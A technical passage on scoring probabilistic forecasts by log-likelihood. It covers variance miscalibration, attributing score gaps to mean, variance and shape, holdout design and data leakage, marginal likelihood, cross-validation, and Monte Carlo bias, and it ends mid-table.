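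The pattern is similar for yes-or-no events. Machete, in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011), proved that if two stated probabilities miss the true one by the same amount on either side, the more cautious one (closer to 0.5) has the better expected log score. If an event has probability 0.8, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected log score of −0.526, and a forecast of 0.9 has one of −0.545.

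A forecaster who is unsure of the variance should therefore lean towards the larger values. Suppose the expected squared error is equally likely to be ½ or 2. The best variance to state is the arithmetic mean of the two, 1.25, which scores 0.013 nat higher on average than their geometric mean, 1.

When the stated variance changes from date to date, the average of the standardised squared errors $e_t^2/v_t$ replaces $1/r$. If that average is $k$, multiplying every stated variance by $k$ would have raised the mean score by $\tfrac12(k - 1 - \ln k)$. This gain measures only the error in the overall level of the variances, not whether they rose and fell at the right times.

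### When the worse point forecaster scores higher

A misstated variance can outweigh a more accurate mean. According to the table, a forecaster who states half the correct variance scores lower than one who states the correct variance, unless the second forecaster's RMSE is more than 17% higher. Deshpande and colleagues constructed two cases in which the ranking by log score contradicts the ranking by RMSE.

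Their first case uses Gaussian process regression, which fits a flexible curve to data and gives a Gaussian distribution around it. The data were 100 noisy points on a sine wave, with a noise variance of 0.1. One model assumed a periodic curve and had its noise variance fixed at 1.6, far too high. The other did not assume periodicity and estimated all its settings from the data. The periodic model recovered the wave and had an RMSE of 0.355 on 10,000 test points. The other model fitted a flat line and had an RMSE of 0.737, yet it had the higher test log-likelihood.

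The ratio of stated variance to mean squared error accounts for the reversal. The periodic model's mean squared error was 0.126, so its stated variance of 1.6 was 12.7 times as large. This lowers its average log-likelihood by 0.810 nat compared with stating a variance equal to its mean squared error, while its lower RMSE raises it by only $\ln(0.737/0.355) = 0.730$ nat. If each model's stated variance was roughly constant, the periodic model averaged about −1.19, and the flat model could reach −1.11 by stating a variance equal to its own mean squared error.

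One might object that nobody would fix the noise variance at 1.6. In the second case, maximum likelihood chose every free parameter, using 100,000 observations. The outcome followed a line, $y = x$, with noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. One model had the right line but assumed Gaussian noise. The other assumed Laplace noise but forced its line to start 0.45 too high at $x = 0$. On 395,000 test points, the results were:

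| Model | Mean log score | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Right line, Gaussian noise | −1.420 | 1.000 |
| Wrong line, Laplace noise | −1.389 | 1.025 |

The standard error of each score is 0.002 and the confidence intervals of the RMSEs do not overlap, so chance does not explain the disagreement. Here the Gaussian model had the right variance but scored worse because of the shape of its distribution.

Deshpande and colleagues conclude that the disagreement matters little to someone who cares about the log score itself, but may matter to someone who uses it as a stand-in for some other loss. Both of their examples depend on models that are wrong in some respect, which they regard as unavoidable in practice. They advise stating the goal of the analysis first and choosing a measure to suit it, such as squared error when the goal is an accurate mean.

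Training can produce the same disagreement. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* notes that when a neural network learns its means and variances together by maximising the Gaussian score, the gradient that corrects each mean is proportional to $1/v$. Once the network predicts a large variance for some cases, it learns little more about their means.

The score can also rise with hardly any change in point error. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) trained networks to output a Gaussian distribution for the unknown parameters of a simulator. One change to the training objective raised the test log-likelihood by about 0.9 nat with little change in the mean squared error. Because the distribution was still Gaussian, most of that gain must have come from the stated variances.

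### Finding the source of a lead

A lead in log score can come from the means, the variances or the shape of the distributions. To find out which, an analyst can build hybrid forecasts that combine parts of both models and score them on the same observations. The first step is to write each predictive density in terms of its mean $\mu_t$, its standard deviation $s_t$ and a shape $f_t$, which is a density with mean 0 and variance 1:

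$$\ln p_t(y_t) = -\ln s_t + \ln f_t(z_t), \qquad z_t = \frac{y_t - \mu_t}{s_t}.$$

*Neural Score-Driven Volatility and Risk Forecasting* (2026) scores its forecasts of daily returns in this form, with the sign reversed. Fixing the variance of the shape at 1 matters, because otherwise a change of shape would also change the stated variance. The procedure for comparing models A and B is then:

1. Save $\mu_t$, $s_t$ and $f_t$ from both models for every holdout date, as the models issued them.
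2. Score model A.
3. Replace A's means with B's, keep A's standard deviations and shapes, and score again.
4. Replace the standard deviations as well, and score again.
5. Replace the shapes, which completes the change to model B.

The change in mean log score at each step, which can be computed without refitting any model, measures what that component contributed. The changes add up to the whole gap.

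The split depends on the order in which the analyst replaces predicted values with actual ones. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (Mei and Lin, 2026) illustrates this with sales, the product of price and volume. A model predicts a price of 2 dollars and a volume of 16, but the actual values are 1 dollar and 10, so it overstates sales by 22 dollars. Correcting the price first attributes 16 dollars to price and 6 to volume. Correcting the volume first attributes 10 to price and 12 to volume. The amount attributed to the component corrected first includes the 6 dollars that come from the interaction between the two errors.

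Point error and stated variance interact in the Gaussian log score because it divides squared error by variance. The same reduction in squared error therefore improves the score more when the stated variance is small. The two Gaussian processes discussed earlier show this if their stated variances are treated as constants, 1.6 for the periodic model and 0.543 for the flat one. In moving from the periodic model to the flat one, changing the mean first loses 0.130 nats because the flat model's mean is worse, and then changing the variance gains 0.210. Changing the variance first gains 0.464 nats, and then changing the mean loses 0.384. The total gain is 0.080 nats either way.

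The hybrid with the periodic model's mean and the flat model's variance scores −0.730, well above both original models, so the periodic model needs only a smaller stated variance.

Deshpande and colleagues' second case involves all three components. Because the data-generating process is known, we can calculate the expected score of every hybrid exactly. The table shows the change from the Gaussian model to the Laplace model.

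| Order of swaps | Mean | Variance | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, variance, shape | −0.025 | 0.000 | +0.054 | +0.029 |
| Shape, variance, mean | −0.042 | −0.001 | +0.072 | +0.029 |
| Average of all six orders | −0.034 | 0.000 | +0.063 | +0.029 |

In every order, the gain from the shape is larger than the loss from the worse line. The total agrees with the published gap of 0.031 within sampling error.

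Mei and Lin recommend the average over all orders, known as the Shapley value, because it does not depend on an arbitrary choice of order. In *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), they note that $k$ components require $2^k - 2$ hybrids besides the two originals, which is six for mean, variance and shape. They also warn that every hybrid has to make sense. For example, shifting a distribution over positive values to a lower mean could put probability on negative ones, in which case it is better to treat mean and shape as one component.

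Researchers can also combine different means and variances when they specify the models. *Minnesota BART* (2025), which forecasts US output and interest rates with ensembles of regression trees, scores every version of its mean function twice, once with a constant variance and once with a time-varying one. This comparison differs slightly from one using hybrids of saved forecasts, because each combination is fitted afresh and its mean can adapt to its variance.

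### The Monte Carlo dropout comparisons

A widely used benchmark for neural networks shows why the split is necessary. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network. Monte Carlo dropout also switches units off during prediction, runs the network many times, and measures uncertainty as the spread of the answers plus a noise variance. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, compared it on ten datasets with two methods designed to capture uncertainty, one of which was probabilistic backpropagation (PBP). They chose the noise variance by its log-likelihood on validation data.

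Dropout had the highest test log-likelihood on all ten datasets. The paper's appendix argues that this score indicates the quality of a model's uncertainty, since it penalises both excessive uncertainty and overconfidence. But dropout also had the lower RMSE on nine of the ten, as Sluijterman and colleagues point out, so it isn't clear whether the gain came from better uncertainty estimates or better point forecasts.

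The published averages allow a rough split of dropout's lead over PBP. If both methods had stated a correct constant variance, the lead would have been $\ln(\mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{PBP}}/\mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{dropout}})$. Any difference between this and the actual lead must come from the stated variances and the shapes of the predictive distributions. The table leaves out two datasets whose RMSEs are rounded too coarsely and one with only a single test.

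| Dataset | RMSE, PBP | RMSE, dropout | Lead in log score | Lead implied by RMSE | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 3.01 | 2.97 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Concrete strength | 5.67 | 5.23 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Energy efficiency | 1.80 | 1.66 | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| Power plant | 4.12 | 4.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Protein structure | 4.73 | 4.36 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Red wine quality | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
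| Yacht resistance | 1.02 | 1.11 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.16 |

On the protein data, dropout's lead comes entirely from its more accurate point forecasts. Both methods scored almost exactly what a Gaussian forecast with their RMSE and the right variance would average, so dropout's uncertainty estimates were no better than PBP's. On the yacht data, dropout led because of its uncertainty estimates, despite worse point forecasts. It came within 0.03 nat of the Gaussian score for its RMSE, while PBP fell 0.19 short of its own. On the energy data, dropout's lead was smaller than its advantage in RMSE would imply, so its stated distributions were probably worse than PBP's.

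These remainders are approximate because the scores and RMSEs are averages over repeated random splits of the data. The Boston remainder is uncertain, since the standard errors of the scores are 0.06 and 0.09. Separating the effects of variance and shape would require the individual predictions, which can't be recovered from published averages. A better-controlled comparison on the same data supports the same conclusion. When Gal and Ghahramani reran the Boston experiment with dropout turned off, the log-likelihood fell from −2.46 to −2.59 and the RMSE rose from 2.97 to 3.07. The change in RMSE accounts for only 0.03 of the 0.13 nat drop.

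Neither part of dropout's lead is a fixed property of the method. *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2018) trained the dropout networks to convergence instead of for a limited time, found substantially better RMSEs and log-likelihoods, and concluded that the earlier timed comparisons were unrepresentative. In *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression* (2019), by contrast, both versions of Monte Carlo dropout had lower log-likelihoods than the corresponding version of mean-field variational inference on eight of nine datasets. On the yacht data, one version of dropout scored −2.48 and its counterpart scored −1.25. Point error alone would explain that gap only if dropout's RMSE were 3.4 times its counterpart's.

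## Setting up the holdout

The log score is informative only if the forecaster stated each density without knowing the outcome. In a study of historical data the outcomes are already on file, so the analyst has to keep them out of the forecasts deliberately. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Cut the data at one point in time, with the holdout after the cut.
2. Using only data from before the cut, choose the transformations, the model's form, any priors and the schedule for refitting.
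3. At each holdout date in order, forecast, score the forecast, and only then add the observed value to the data.

Holding out the end of the series, instead of a random sample, tests the model on the task it will face in use, which is predicting later observations from earlier ones. Simonis, White and Ernest call this an end-sample holdout in *Evaluating Probabilistic Ecological Forecasts*, and cite a 1995 study in which models chosen this way tended to do better on new data than models chosen by cross-validation.

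### State, parameters and settings

Updating a model after each observation can mean several things. Take a model of daily returns whose variance follows recent squared errors:

- Its state is the current variance estimate, which changes every day.
- Its parameters include the weight on the latest squared error, which the analyst estimates from data.
- Its settings are the analyst's choices, such as a Gaussian or a heavier-tailed distribution.

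The model has to update its state with each new observation. Otherwise the forecast for the tenth holdout day would be ten steps ahead instead of one. Refitting the parameters is optional. The analyst may also choose the settings again during the holdout, using only earlier data each time, but the score then measures the whole selection procedure rather than a single model.

Katz (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, notes that routine refreshes often change the model form along with the parameters. He cites a 2024 study by Spiliotis and Petropoulos in which choosing the form less often gave similar or better accuracy and saved a good deal of computing time. In Katz's own test on 47,982 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, the choice of form had little effect on average. Freezing the settings at the cut is therefore probably a small handicap for series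 like these.

The analyst has to choose an estimation window for the parameters. A frozen window keeps the estimates made before the cut, an expanding window uses all data so far, and a rolling window uses only a fixed number of recent observations. Suppose a forecaster has seen 500 independent observations with known variance $\sigma^2$ and needs to estimate only their mean. Averaging $n$ of them lowers the expected score by $1/(2n)$ nat relative to using the true mean, because the average's error has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The table also includes the loss that results when the mean has moved.

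| Window | Data used | Cost if the mean is stable | Cost if the mean moved by half a standard deviation 50 observations ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | First 250 | 0.002 | 0.127 |
| Expanding | All 500 | 0.001 | 0.102 |
| Rolling | Last 50 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A frozen window tests whether a single fit stays accurate over the holdout. An expanding window tests the model under the model's assumption that its parameters are constant. A rolling window tests the model together with the assumption that old data are misleading. If that assumption is false, discarding the old data makes the estimates noisier.

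Analysts can also refit every week or month. Refitting at every observation should in theory give the most accurate forecasts, according to *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025). In practice, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) found that models trained on many series at once often stayed accurate across a wide range of refitting schedules.

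### Leaks

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) defines a leak as information that reaches the model but would have been unavailable when the forecast was due. Leaks can raise the score without improving the forecasts.

Holdout data often leak into forecasts through scaling, when analysts subtract a series' mean and divide by its standard deviation before fitting. Suppose the mean is zero throughout and the variance is 1 in the training data and 4 in an equally long holdout. A forecaster who knows only the training data issues a normal forecast with variance 1, and the expected score is −2.919 per holdout observation. Another forecaster scales by the standard deviation of the whole series, whose variance is 2.5, and also issues a forecast with variance 1. In the original units that forecast has a variance of 2.5 and an expected score of −2.177. The leak raises the expected score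 by 0.742 nats per observation, several times the largest lead in the Monte Carlo dropout table.

A smoothed variance leaks if the average includes the day it is meant to forecast, which an off-by-one index can cause. Suppose the variance estimate entering the day is 1 and the smoother gives each new squared error a weight of 6%. If the day's error is 4, the correct forecast scores −8.919, while the leaky forecast, with its variance already raised to 1.90, scores −5.450. On a day with no error, the leak raises the score by 0.031 nat. This leak cannot lower the score on any day, because the best variance in hindsight is the squared error and the leak always moves the estimate towards it. A smoother that averages over days on both sides leaks even if it skips the day being forecast, since volatile days tend to cluster.

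Revised economic data can leak information that wasn't available when a forecast would have been made. The first estimate of US growth in the first quarter of 2022 was −1.4%, and later releases revised it to −1.5% and then −1.6% (Agyekum and Obese, 2026, *Forecasting in the Fog*). A much larger revision in 2011 changed the estimated 2007–2009 contraction in US output from 4.1 to 5.1 percent (Kuang, 2026, *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data*).

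Suppose a quantity moves by random steps of variance 1, and the first published figure for each value has an independent error of variance 0.5. A forecaster who centres each forecast on the final figure for the previous value can expect an average log-likelihood of −1.419. Centring it on the first published figure instead raises the expected squared error to 1.5 and lowers the best expected score to −1.622. Testing on today's revised data would therefore inflate the model's expected score by 0.203 nat.

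The remedy is to fit the model at each date on that date's vintage, meaning the data set as it stood then. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) does this for US growth and inflation, and scores each forecast against the figure in the vintage two quarters after the target quarter. The analyst should choose the release to score against before seeing any results. Splitting revised data by date without restoring the vintages is only what the survey *Forecasting* (2020) calls "pseudo real time".

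Evidence on how much vintages matter is mixed. Pfarrhofer (2020), in *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions*, ranked macroeconomic models by log score on both revised and real-time data. For one-month-ahead forecasts of the euro area, the model that ranked first on revised data ranked second to last on real-time data, partly because recent figures were still missing at the forecast date. For the United States the two rankings largely agreed, especially after 2010. Agyekum and Obese found only small differences in accuracy for eight models of US inflation, but they compared point forecasts, and the consumer price index they forecast is revised little after publication. *Forecasting* reports Clements's argument that allowing for revisions should help density forecasts more than point forecasts.

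Tuning settings on the holdout also biases the score upward. Suppose ten candidates are equally good and their mean log scores have independent, roughly Gaussian errors with a standard error of 0.02 nat. The highest score exceeds its true value by 1.54 standard errors on average, or 0.031 nat. With 100 candidates the excess is 0.050 nat. In practice the excess is usually smaller because the candidates are scored on the same outcomes and so share part of the error. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, estimate this bias without refitting any model and stress that it is negligible when one model is much better than the rest.

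The simplest protection is for the analyst to tune on a validation stretch that ends where the holdout begins, and then score the holdout once. Even this fails if the analyst designed the model after looking at the whole series. Geweke (1994), in *Bayesian Comparison of Econometric Models*, considered this the usual situation in economics and concluded that only observations collected after the model was built can provide a fair test.

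Many neural networks are trained on short windows of consecutive values. If the analyst builds the windows before dividing the data, some windows straddle the boundary and carry test values into training. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured the effect of this leak on 1,462 days of temperatures. Under ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine blocks and tests on the tenth, the leak lowered the RMSE by up to 20.5%, from 2.89 to 2.30. For a Gaussian forecast with the right variance, that drop would raise the average log-likelihood by 0.23 nat. A single time-ordered split kept the effect on RMSE below 5% in most configurations.

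Some networks are pretrained on large public collections of time series, which may include the holdout. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a benchmark that includes three data sets on which the pretrained models had been trained. On those three, their advantage in mean squared error over the best models without pretraining was 47% to 184%, compared with 0.3% to 14% on data outside their training sets. (The larger figure must be relative to the pretrained models' own error, since no error can fall by more than 100%.) *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for pretrained models, describes two ways to avoid this problem. The organisers can withhold the test data, but then researchers cannot see where their models fail. They can also collect forecasts before the outcomes exist, but this may mean waiting months.

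### Log scores and the marginal likelihood

Let a Bayesian model have a density $f$ for the data, given parameters $\theta$, and a prior $\pi(\theta)$. Its marginal likelihood for the first $t$ observations is

$$m_t = \int \prod_{s=1}^{t} f(y_s \mid y_1,\dots,y_{s-1},\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta, \qquad m_0 = 1.$$

After $t-1$ observations, the posterior distribution of the parameters is the prior times the first $t-1$ factors, divided by $m_{t-1}$. The predictive density averages the next factor over this posterior, so

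$$p_t(y_t) = \int f(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\theta)\,\pi(\theta \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\,d\theta = \frac{m_t}{m_{t-1}}.$$

Taking logarithms and adding over all dates cancels everything except the last term:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t(y_t) = \ln m_T - \ln m_0 = \ln m_T.$$

One-step-ahead log scores add up to the model's log marginal likelihood only if the prior is proper (integrates to 1), the estimation window is expanding, and the forecasts average over the parameters. Log scores from a rolling window or from plug-in estimates are still usable, but they do not add up to the log marginal likelihood.

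The first terms in the sum depend heavily on the prior. Suppose the observations are Gaussian with variance 1 around an unknown mean, and the prior for the mean is Gaussian around zero with standard deviation $s$. The first predictive density then has variance $1+s^2$. If $y_1 = 1$, the first log score is −3.231 with $s = 10$ and −5.524 with $s = 100$. After one observation the posterior is almost the same in both cases, so if $y_2 = 2$, the second log scores differ by only 0.004. Widening the prior further lowers the first term without limit but leaves the later forecasts practically unchanged.

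Geweke proposed treating an initial stretch of the data as part of the prior. The analyst starts from a vague distribution, updates it on the training stretch, and uses the resulting posterior as the prior for the observations being scored. The sum of the remaining log scores is $\ln m_T - \ln m_{t_0}$. If the training stretch is long enough, this sum is rarely sensitive to the starting distribution.

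Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, show how much of the marginal likelihood comes from forecasts based on little data. Leave-$p$-out cross-validation holds out $p$ of the $n$ observations, fits the model to the rest, and averages the log scores of the held-out observations over every possible choice of $p$ observations. Fong and Holmes prove that the log marginal likelihood is the sum of these averages over all $p$ from 1 to $n$. The proof assumes that the order of the data carries no information, so the chain rule holds for every ordering. Averaging the chain rule over all orderings turns the term with $n-p$ past observations into the leave-$p$-out score.

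A tenth of the terms therefore come from forecasts that use, on average, less than 5% of the available data. Fong and Holmes show the consequences with 100 points scattered around a straight line. They compared a constant, a line and a quadratic curve, and varied the prior variance of the coefficients other than the intercept. The right half of the table leaves out forecasts based on fewer than ten observations and rescales the totals to 100 observations.

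| Model | Log marginal likelihood, prior variance 1 | Log marginal likelihood, prior variance 10,000 | After training on 10%, prior variance 1 | After training on 10%, prior variance 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −158.82 | −158.82 | −153.80 | −153.80 |
| Line (true) | −156.26 | −160.81 | −150.77 | −150.91 |
| Quadratic | −157.80 | −166.93 | −151.90 | −152.30 |

With the vague prior, the marginal likelihood is higher for the constant, which is the wrong model. Making the prior standard deviation of the line's slope a hundred times larger lowers the line's log marginal likelihood by 4.55 nats, close to $\ln 100 = 4.61$. After a short training stretch, the line scores higher under both priors. The theorem does not carry over to time series, where order matters, but early one-step forecasts from a vague prior have the same weakness.

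The marginal likelihood also covers every variable in the model, including ones nobody needs to forecast. Kontkanen, Silander and colleagues (1999), in *On Supervised Selection of Bayesian Networks*, used it to choose classifiers on 18 data sets and got mediocre results. The sequential score of the class variable alone did best. An analyst who wants forecasts of inflation from a model of ten economic series should likewise score only the density for inflation.

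### Cross-validation

Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each observation from all the others, including later ones. Suppose each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise of variance 1. A value then has variance 1 given only the past, but $1/(1+0.9^2) = 0.55$ given the values on both sides. The smaller variance raises the expected log score by 0.297 nat, a gain that no forecaster could obtain from past data alone. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) uses a process of this kind to show that leave-one-out scores do not measure forecasting performance one to ten steps ahead.

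Leave-future-out cross-validation refits the model at each date on past data only, so it is the same as one-step-ahead scoring with an expanding window. Refitting a Bayesian model at every date is slow, so Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, reweight the parameter draws from an earlier fit and refit only when the weights become too uneven.

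One test used the water level of Lake Huron from 1875 to 1972, with 20 years of history required before the first forecast. The exact sum of log scores over the remaining 78 years was −93.48. An approximation that refitted the model three times gave −93.62. The leave-one-out sum was −88.9, too high by about 0.06 nat a year. Leave-one-out is still suitable when the observations have no order in time, or when the analyst cares only about the part of the model that doesn't depend on time.

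### Longer horizons

A good one-step score is weak evidence of good forecasts further ahead. Suppose the true process multiplies each value by 0.98 and adds noise of variance 1, while a random-walk model omits the multiplication. The random walk's expected score is only 0.005 nat below the true model's at one step ahead, but 0.117 nat below at 24 steps (two years of monthly data), because its forecasts keep widening and don't account for the pull back towards zero. Lavine, Lindon and West (2019), in *Adaptive Variable Selection for Sequential Prediction in Multivariate Dynamic Models*, warn that a model with a high marginal likelihood may be "hopeless" several steps ahead, and score models on the forecasts that users need.

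One way to score forecasts $k > 1$ steps ahead is to average the log densities of $y_{t+k}$ given the data up to $t$. Each score is still strictly proper, but the sum is not the log density of the data. The forecast of $y_{t+k}$ does not condition on the observations in between, so multiplying the densities does not follow the chain rule. The sum therefore cannot be interpreted as a marginal likelihood, a code length or the capital of a gambler who bets sequentially on the data. Pajor, Osiewalski and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian ex Post Evaluation of Recursive Multi-Step-Ahead Density Prediction*, say that the average has "no direct Bayesian interpretation". In their simulations, the model that generated the data was sometimes not the best $k$-step forecaster, which can happen when it has more parameters to estimate from a short series.

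The alternative is to score the joint density of the next $k$ values, which also tests whether the model describes how those values depend on each other. Bürkner and colleagues do this for Lake Huron with a four-year horizon and get a sum of −411.41. This is more than four times the one-step sum, largely because most years appear in four overlapping blocks, so only scores for the same horizon are comparable.

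### How long, and which years

Moving the cut earlier leaves more observations to score but fewer for choosing settings. An expanding window partly makes up for this, because the parameter estimates keep improving during the holdout. Fong and Holmes suggest training on 10% or half of the data, or on ten observations per parameter if that is less than 10%. Simonis and colleagues say the holdout should be at least as long as the longest horizon users need.

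Their example shows that this minimum can be too short. They compared three models of counts of desert pocket mice, trapped every four weeks. The seasonal model scored best over 200 starting points, each followed by 12 forecasts. A simpler model scored best on the final 12 counts, because its forecasts tended to be too low and those counts happened to be low too.

A long holdout can also lack varied conditions. Suppose one forecast always states a variance of 1 and another always states 2, while the true variance is 1 on calm days and 4 on turbulent ones. The narrower forecast scores 0.097 nat higher on average on calm days and 0.653 nat lower on turbulent days. It therefore has the higher expected score if fewer than about 13% of the days are turbulent, however long the holdout is. A holdout of ten calm years would favour the narrower forecast with great apparent certainty.

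Model rankings on real data shift in the same way. In Pfarrhofer's year-ahead forecasts for the United States, models that did relatively poorly at shorter horizons gained markedly during the 2008–09 recession. A holdout should therefore include both calm and turbulent periods, and reporting a separate score for each lets readers reweight the average if they expect a different mix.

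## Computing the density at the outcome

Some forecasters supply a formula that gives the density at each outcome. Others supply parameter draws, simulated outcomes or a few quantiles, and the scorer has to work out a density from them. The less the forecaster supplies, the more the score depends on the scorer's choices.

### Formulas with estimated parameters

A Gaussian forecast needs a mean and a variance, and the forecaster usually has to estimate both. A plug-in forecast treats the estimates as the true values. An integrated forecast averages the density over all the parameter values that are still possible.

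Suppose $n$ independent observations come from a Gaussian with unknown mean and variance. Let $\bar y$ be their average, $S$ the sum of their squared deviations from it, and $s^2 = S/(n-1)$. The plug-in forecast is $N(\bar y, s^2)$. For the integrated forecast, take a prior that is flat in the mean and proportional to $1/\sigma$ in the standard deviation, as Boisbunon and Maruyama do in *Inadmissibility of the best equivariant predictive density in the unknown variance case* (2013). If $\sigma$ were known, the forecast would be Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2(1+1/n)$, because the error of the average adds $\sigma^2/n$. The data give $\sigma$ a posterior density proportional to $\sigma^{-n}e^{-S/(2\sigma^2)}$. Averaging the Gaussian over this posterior gives

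$$p(y) \;\propto\; \int_0^\infty \sigma^{-(n+1)} \exp\!\left\{-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left[S + \frac{n(y-\bar y)^2}{n+1}\right]\right\} d\sigma \;\propto\; \left[1 + \frac{n(y-\bar y)^2}{(n+1)S}\right]^{-n/2}.$$

This is a Student t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, centred on $\bar y$ with scale $s\sqrt{1+1/n}$. It has heavier tails than a Gaussian because it mixes Gaussians of many widths.

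When the true standard deviation is 1, a forecaster who knows the true distribution expects a score of −1.419. The other two forecasts can expect:

| Past observations | Plug-in Gaussian | Student t | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $-\infty$ | −1.816 | $\infty$ |
| 5 | −1.984 | −1.638 | 0.346 |
| 10 | −1.568 | −1.523 | 0.046 |
| 50 | −1.440 | −1.439 | 0.001 |

The plug-in forecast does badly in small samples because $s^2$ is sometimes far too small, and there is no limit to how much log-likelihood a forecast can lose by understating the variance. Suppose five past temperatures average 14 degrees with a sample standard deviation of 1. If the next temperature is exactly 14, the plug-in forecast scores −0.919 and the Student t scores −1.072. If it is 17, they score −5.419 and −3.712.

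Uncertainty about the mean contributes very little to the gap. Aitchison proved in 1975 that when the variance is known, the integrated forecast has the better expected score whatever the true mean is, but with five observations the advantage is only 0.009 nat. Widening the plug-in Gaussian helps more. With five observations and an unknown variance, multiplying the estimated variance by 2.4, the best constant factor, recovers 0.262 of the 0.346 nat gap. The remaining 0.084 comes from the heavier tails of the Student t. *On predictive density estimation with additional information* (2017) also improves plug-in forecasts by widening them, for problems where the forecaster has extra information, such as that one mean is at least as large as another.

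The Student t is a good default, but it can be improved on. Boisbunon and Maruyama proved that with two past observations, another prior gives a better expected score whatever the true mean and variance are, and they conjecture that the same holds for any larger finite sample.

A forecaster can score highly even if it integrated incorrectly. Deshpande and colleagues fitted a straight line with constant noise to data whose noise grew with the explanatory variable. They then replaced the exact posterior with deliberately too wide approximations. The test log-likelihood rose as the approximations got worse, because the extra parameter uncertainty made up for noise that the model lacked. The exact posterior put the slope between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability. The approximation with the highest score put it between −0.29 and 1.99, so an analyst using it would have concluded that there might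 be no relationship.

### Parameter draws

For most Bayesian models the integral has no formula. The forecaster instead runs a simulation, usually Markov chain Monte Carlo, that produces $M$ draws $\theta^{(1)},\dots,\theta^{(M)}$ from the posterior distribution given the data up to $t-1$. The scorer evaluates the model's density at the outcome for each draw, averages, and then takes the logarithm:

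$$\hat p_t = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y_t \mid \theta^{(m)}, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}), \qquad \text{score} = \ln \hat p_t.$$

The result depends on whether the densities are averaged before or after taking logarithms. If two draws give densities of 0.2 and 0.002, averaging first gives ln 0.101 = −2.293, while averaging the two logarithms gives −3.912, which is not the log score of any forecast the model makes.

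Averaging first can fail on a computer, because standard double-precision arithmetic turns any density whose logarithm is below about −745 into zero. A joint forecast of 500 series that averages −1.5 nats per series is already past that point. The remedy is to keep the log densities $\ell_m$, subtract the largest of them, $a$, before exponentiating, and add it back afterwards:

$$\ln\hat p_t = a + \ln\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{\ell_m - a} - \ln M.$$

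Even with exact arithmetic, the result is too low on average. The average $\hat p$ is an unbiased estimate of the true density $p$, but its logarithm is not an unbiased estimate of $\ln p$. Expanding the logarithm around $p$ gives

$$\ln\hat p \approx \ln p + \frac{\hat p - p}{p} - \frac{(\hat p - p)^2}{2p^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[\ln\hat p] - \ln p \approx -\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{2p^2}.$$

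The variance of $\ln\hat p$ is about $\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)/p^2$, twice the size of the bias. A scorer can estimate the bias by repeating the simulation with different random seeds and halving the variance of the resulting scores. If the score for one date has a standard deviation of 0.2 nat across seeds, it is too low by about 0.02 nat on average.

The bias is worst for outliers. Far from the centre of the forecast, nearly all draws give the outcome a negligible density, and the average depends on the few draws that happen to lie closest. Gustafsson and Villani derive the size of the effect for a Gaussian with known variance and unknown mean. Let $D$ be the distance of the outcome from the posterior mean, in standard deviations of the noise, and let $c$ be the posterior variance of the mean as a fraction of the noise variance. For a single variable and $M$ independent draws,

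$$\text{bias} \approx -\frac{1}{2M}\left[\sqrt{1+\frac{c^2}{1+2c}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{c\,D^2}{(1+c)(1+2c)}\right) - 1\right].$$

The bias grows rapidly with distance because the formula contains the squared distance $D^2$ inside an exponential. With $c = 0.1$, which corresponds to about ten past observations, and 1,000 draws, the bias is −0.0005 at three standard deviations, −0.007 at six and −0.23 at nine. In simulations with only 50 draws, the formula was accurate up to about three standard deviations but diverged from the simulated bias further out. The bias also grows with the number of variables, because $D^2$ for an ordinary outcome grows in proportion to that number.

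The problem is worse when the variance is unknown, because the true forecast then has the heavy tails of a Student t. A finite set of draws approximates it with a finite mixture of Gaussians, whose tails fall away much faster. Gustafsson and Villani plotted 50 such approximations, each from 100 draws and based on five observations. All of them looked accurate on an ordinary scale, but on the log scale their tails were far too low. If the variance can be integrated out analytically, the forecaster can simulate only the mean, which substantially improved the estimates for severe outliers.

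### One quarter in 1980

Gustafsson and Villani show how this can affect a real analysis. They applied a Bayesian vector autoregression, which forecasts each variable from the recent past of all of them, to US output growth, inflation and the federal funds rate. They trained it on the 43 quarters to the end of 1969 and scored it on the 200 quarters from 1970 to 2019. To choose how strongly the prior should shrink the model's coefficients, they computed the total log score for each candidate shrinkage strength with the estimator above, rerunning the simulation at every date with 5,000 draws. They repeated the exercise five times.

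| Shrinkage setting chosen by | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-then-log | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
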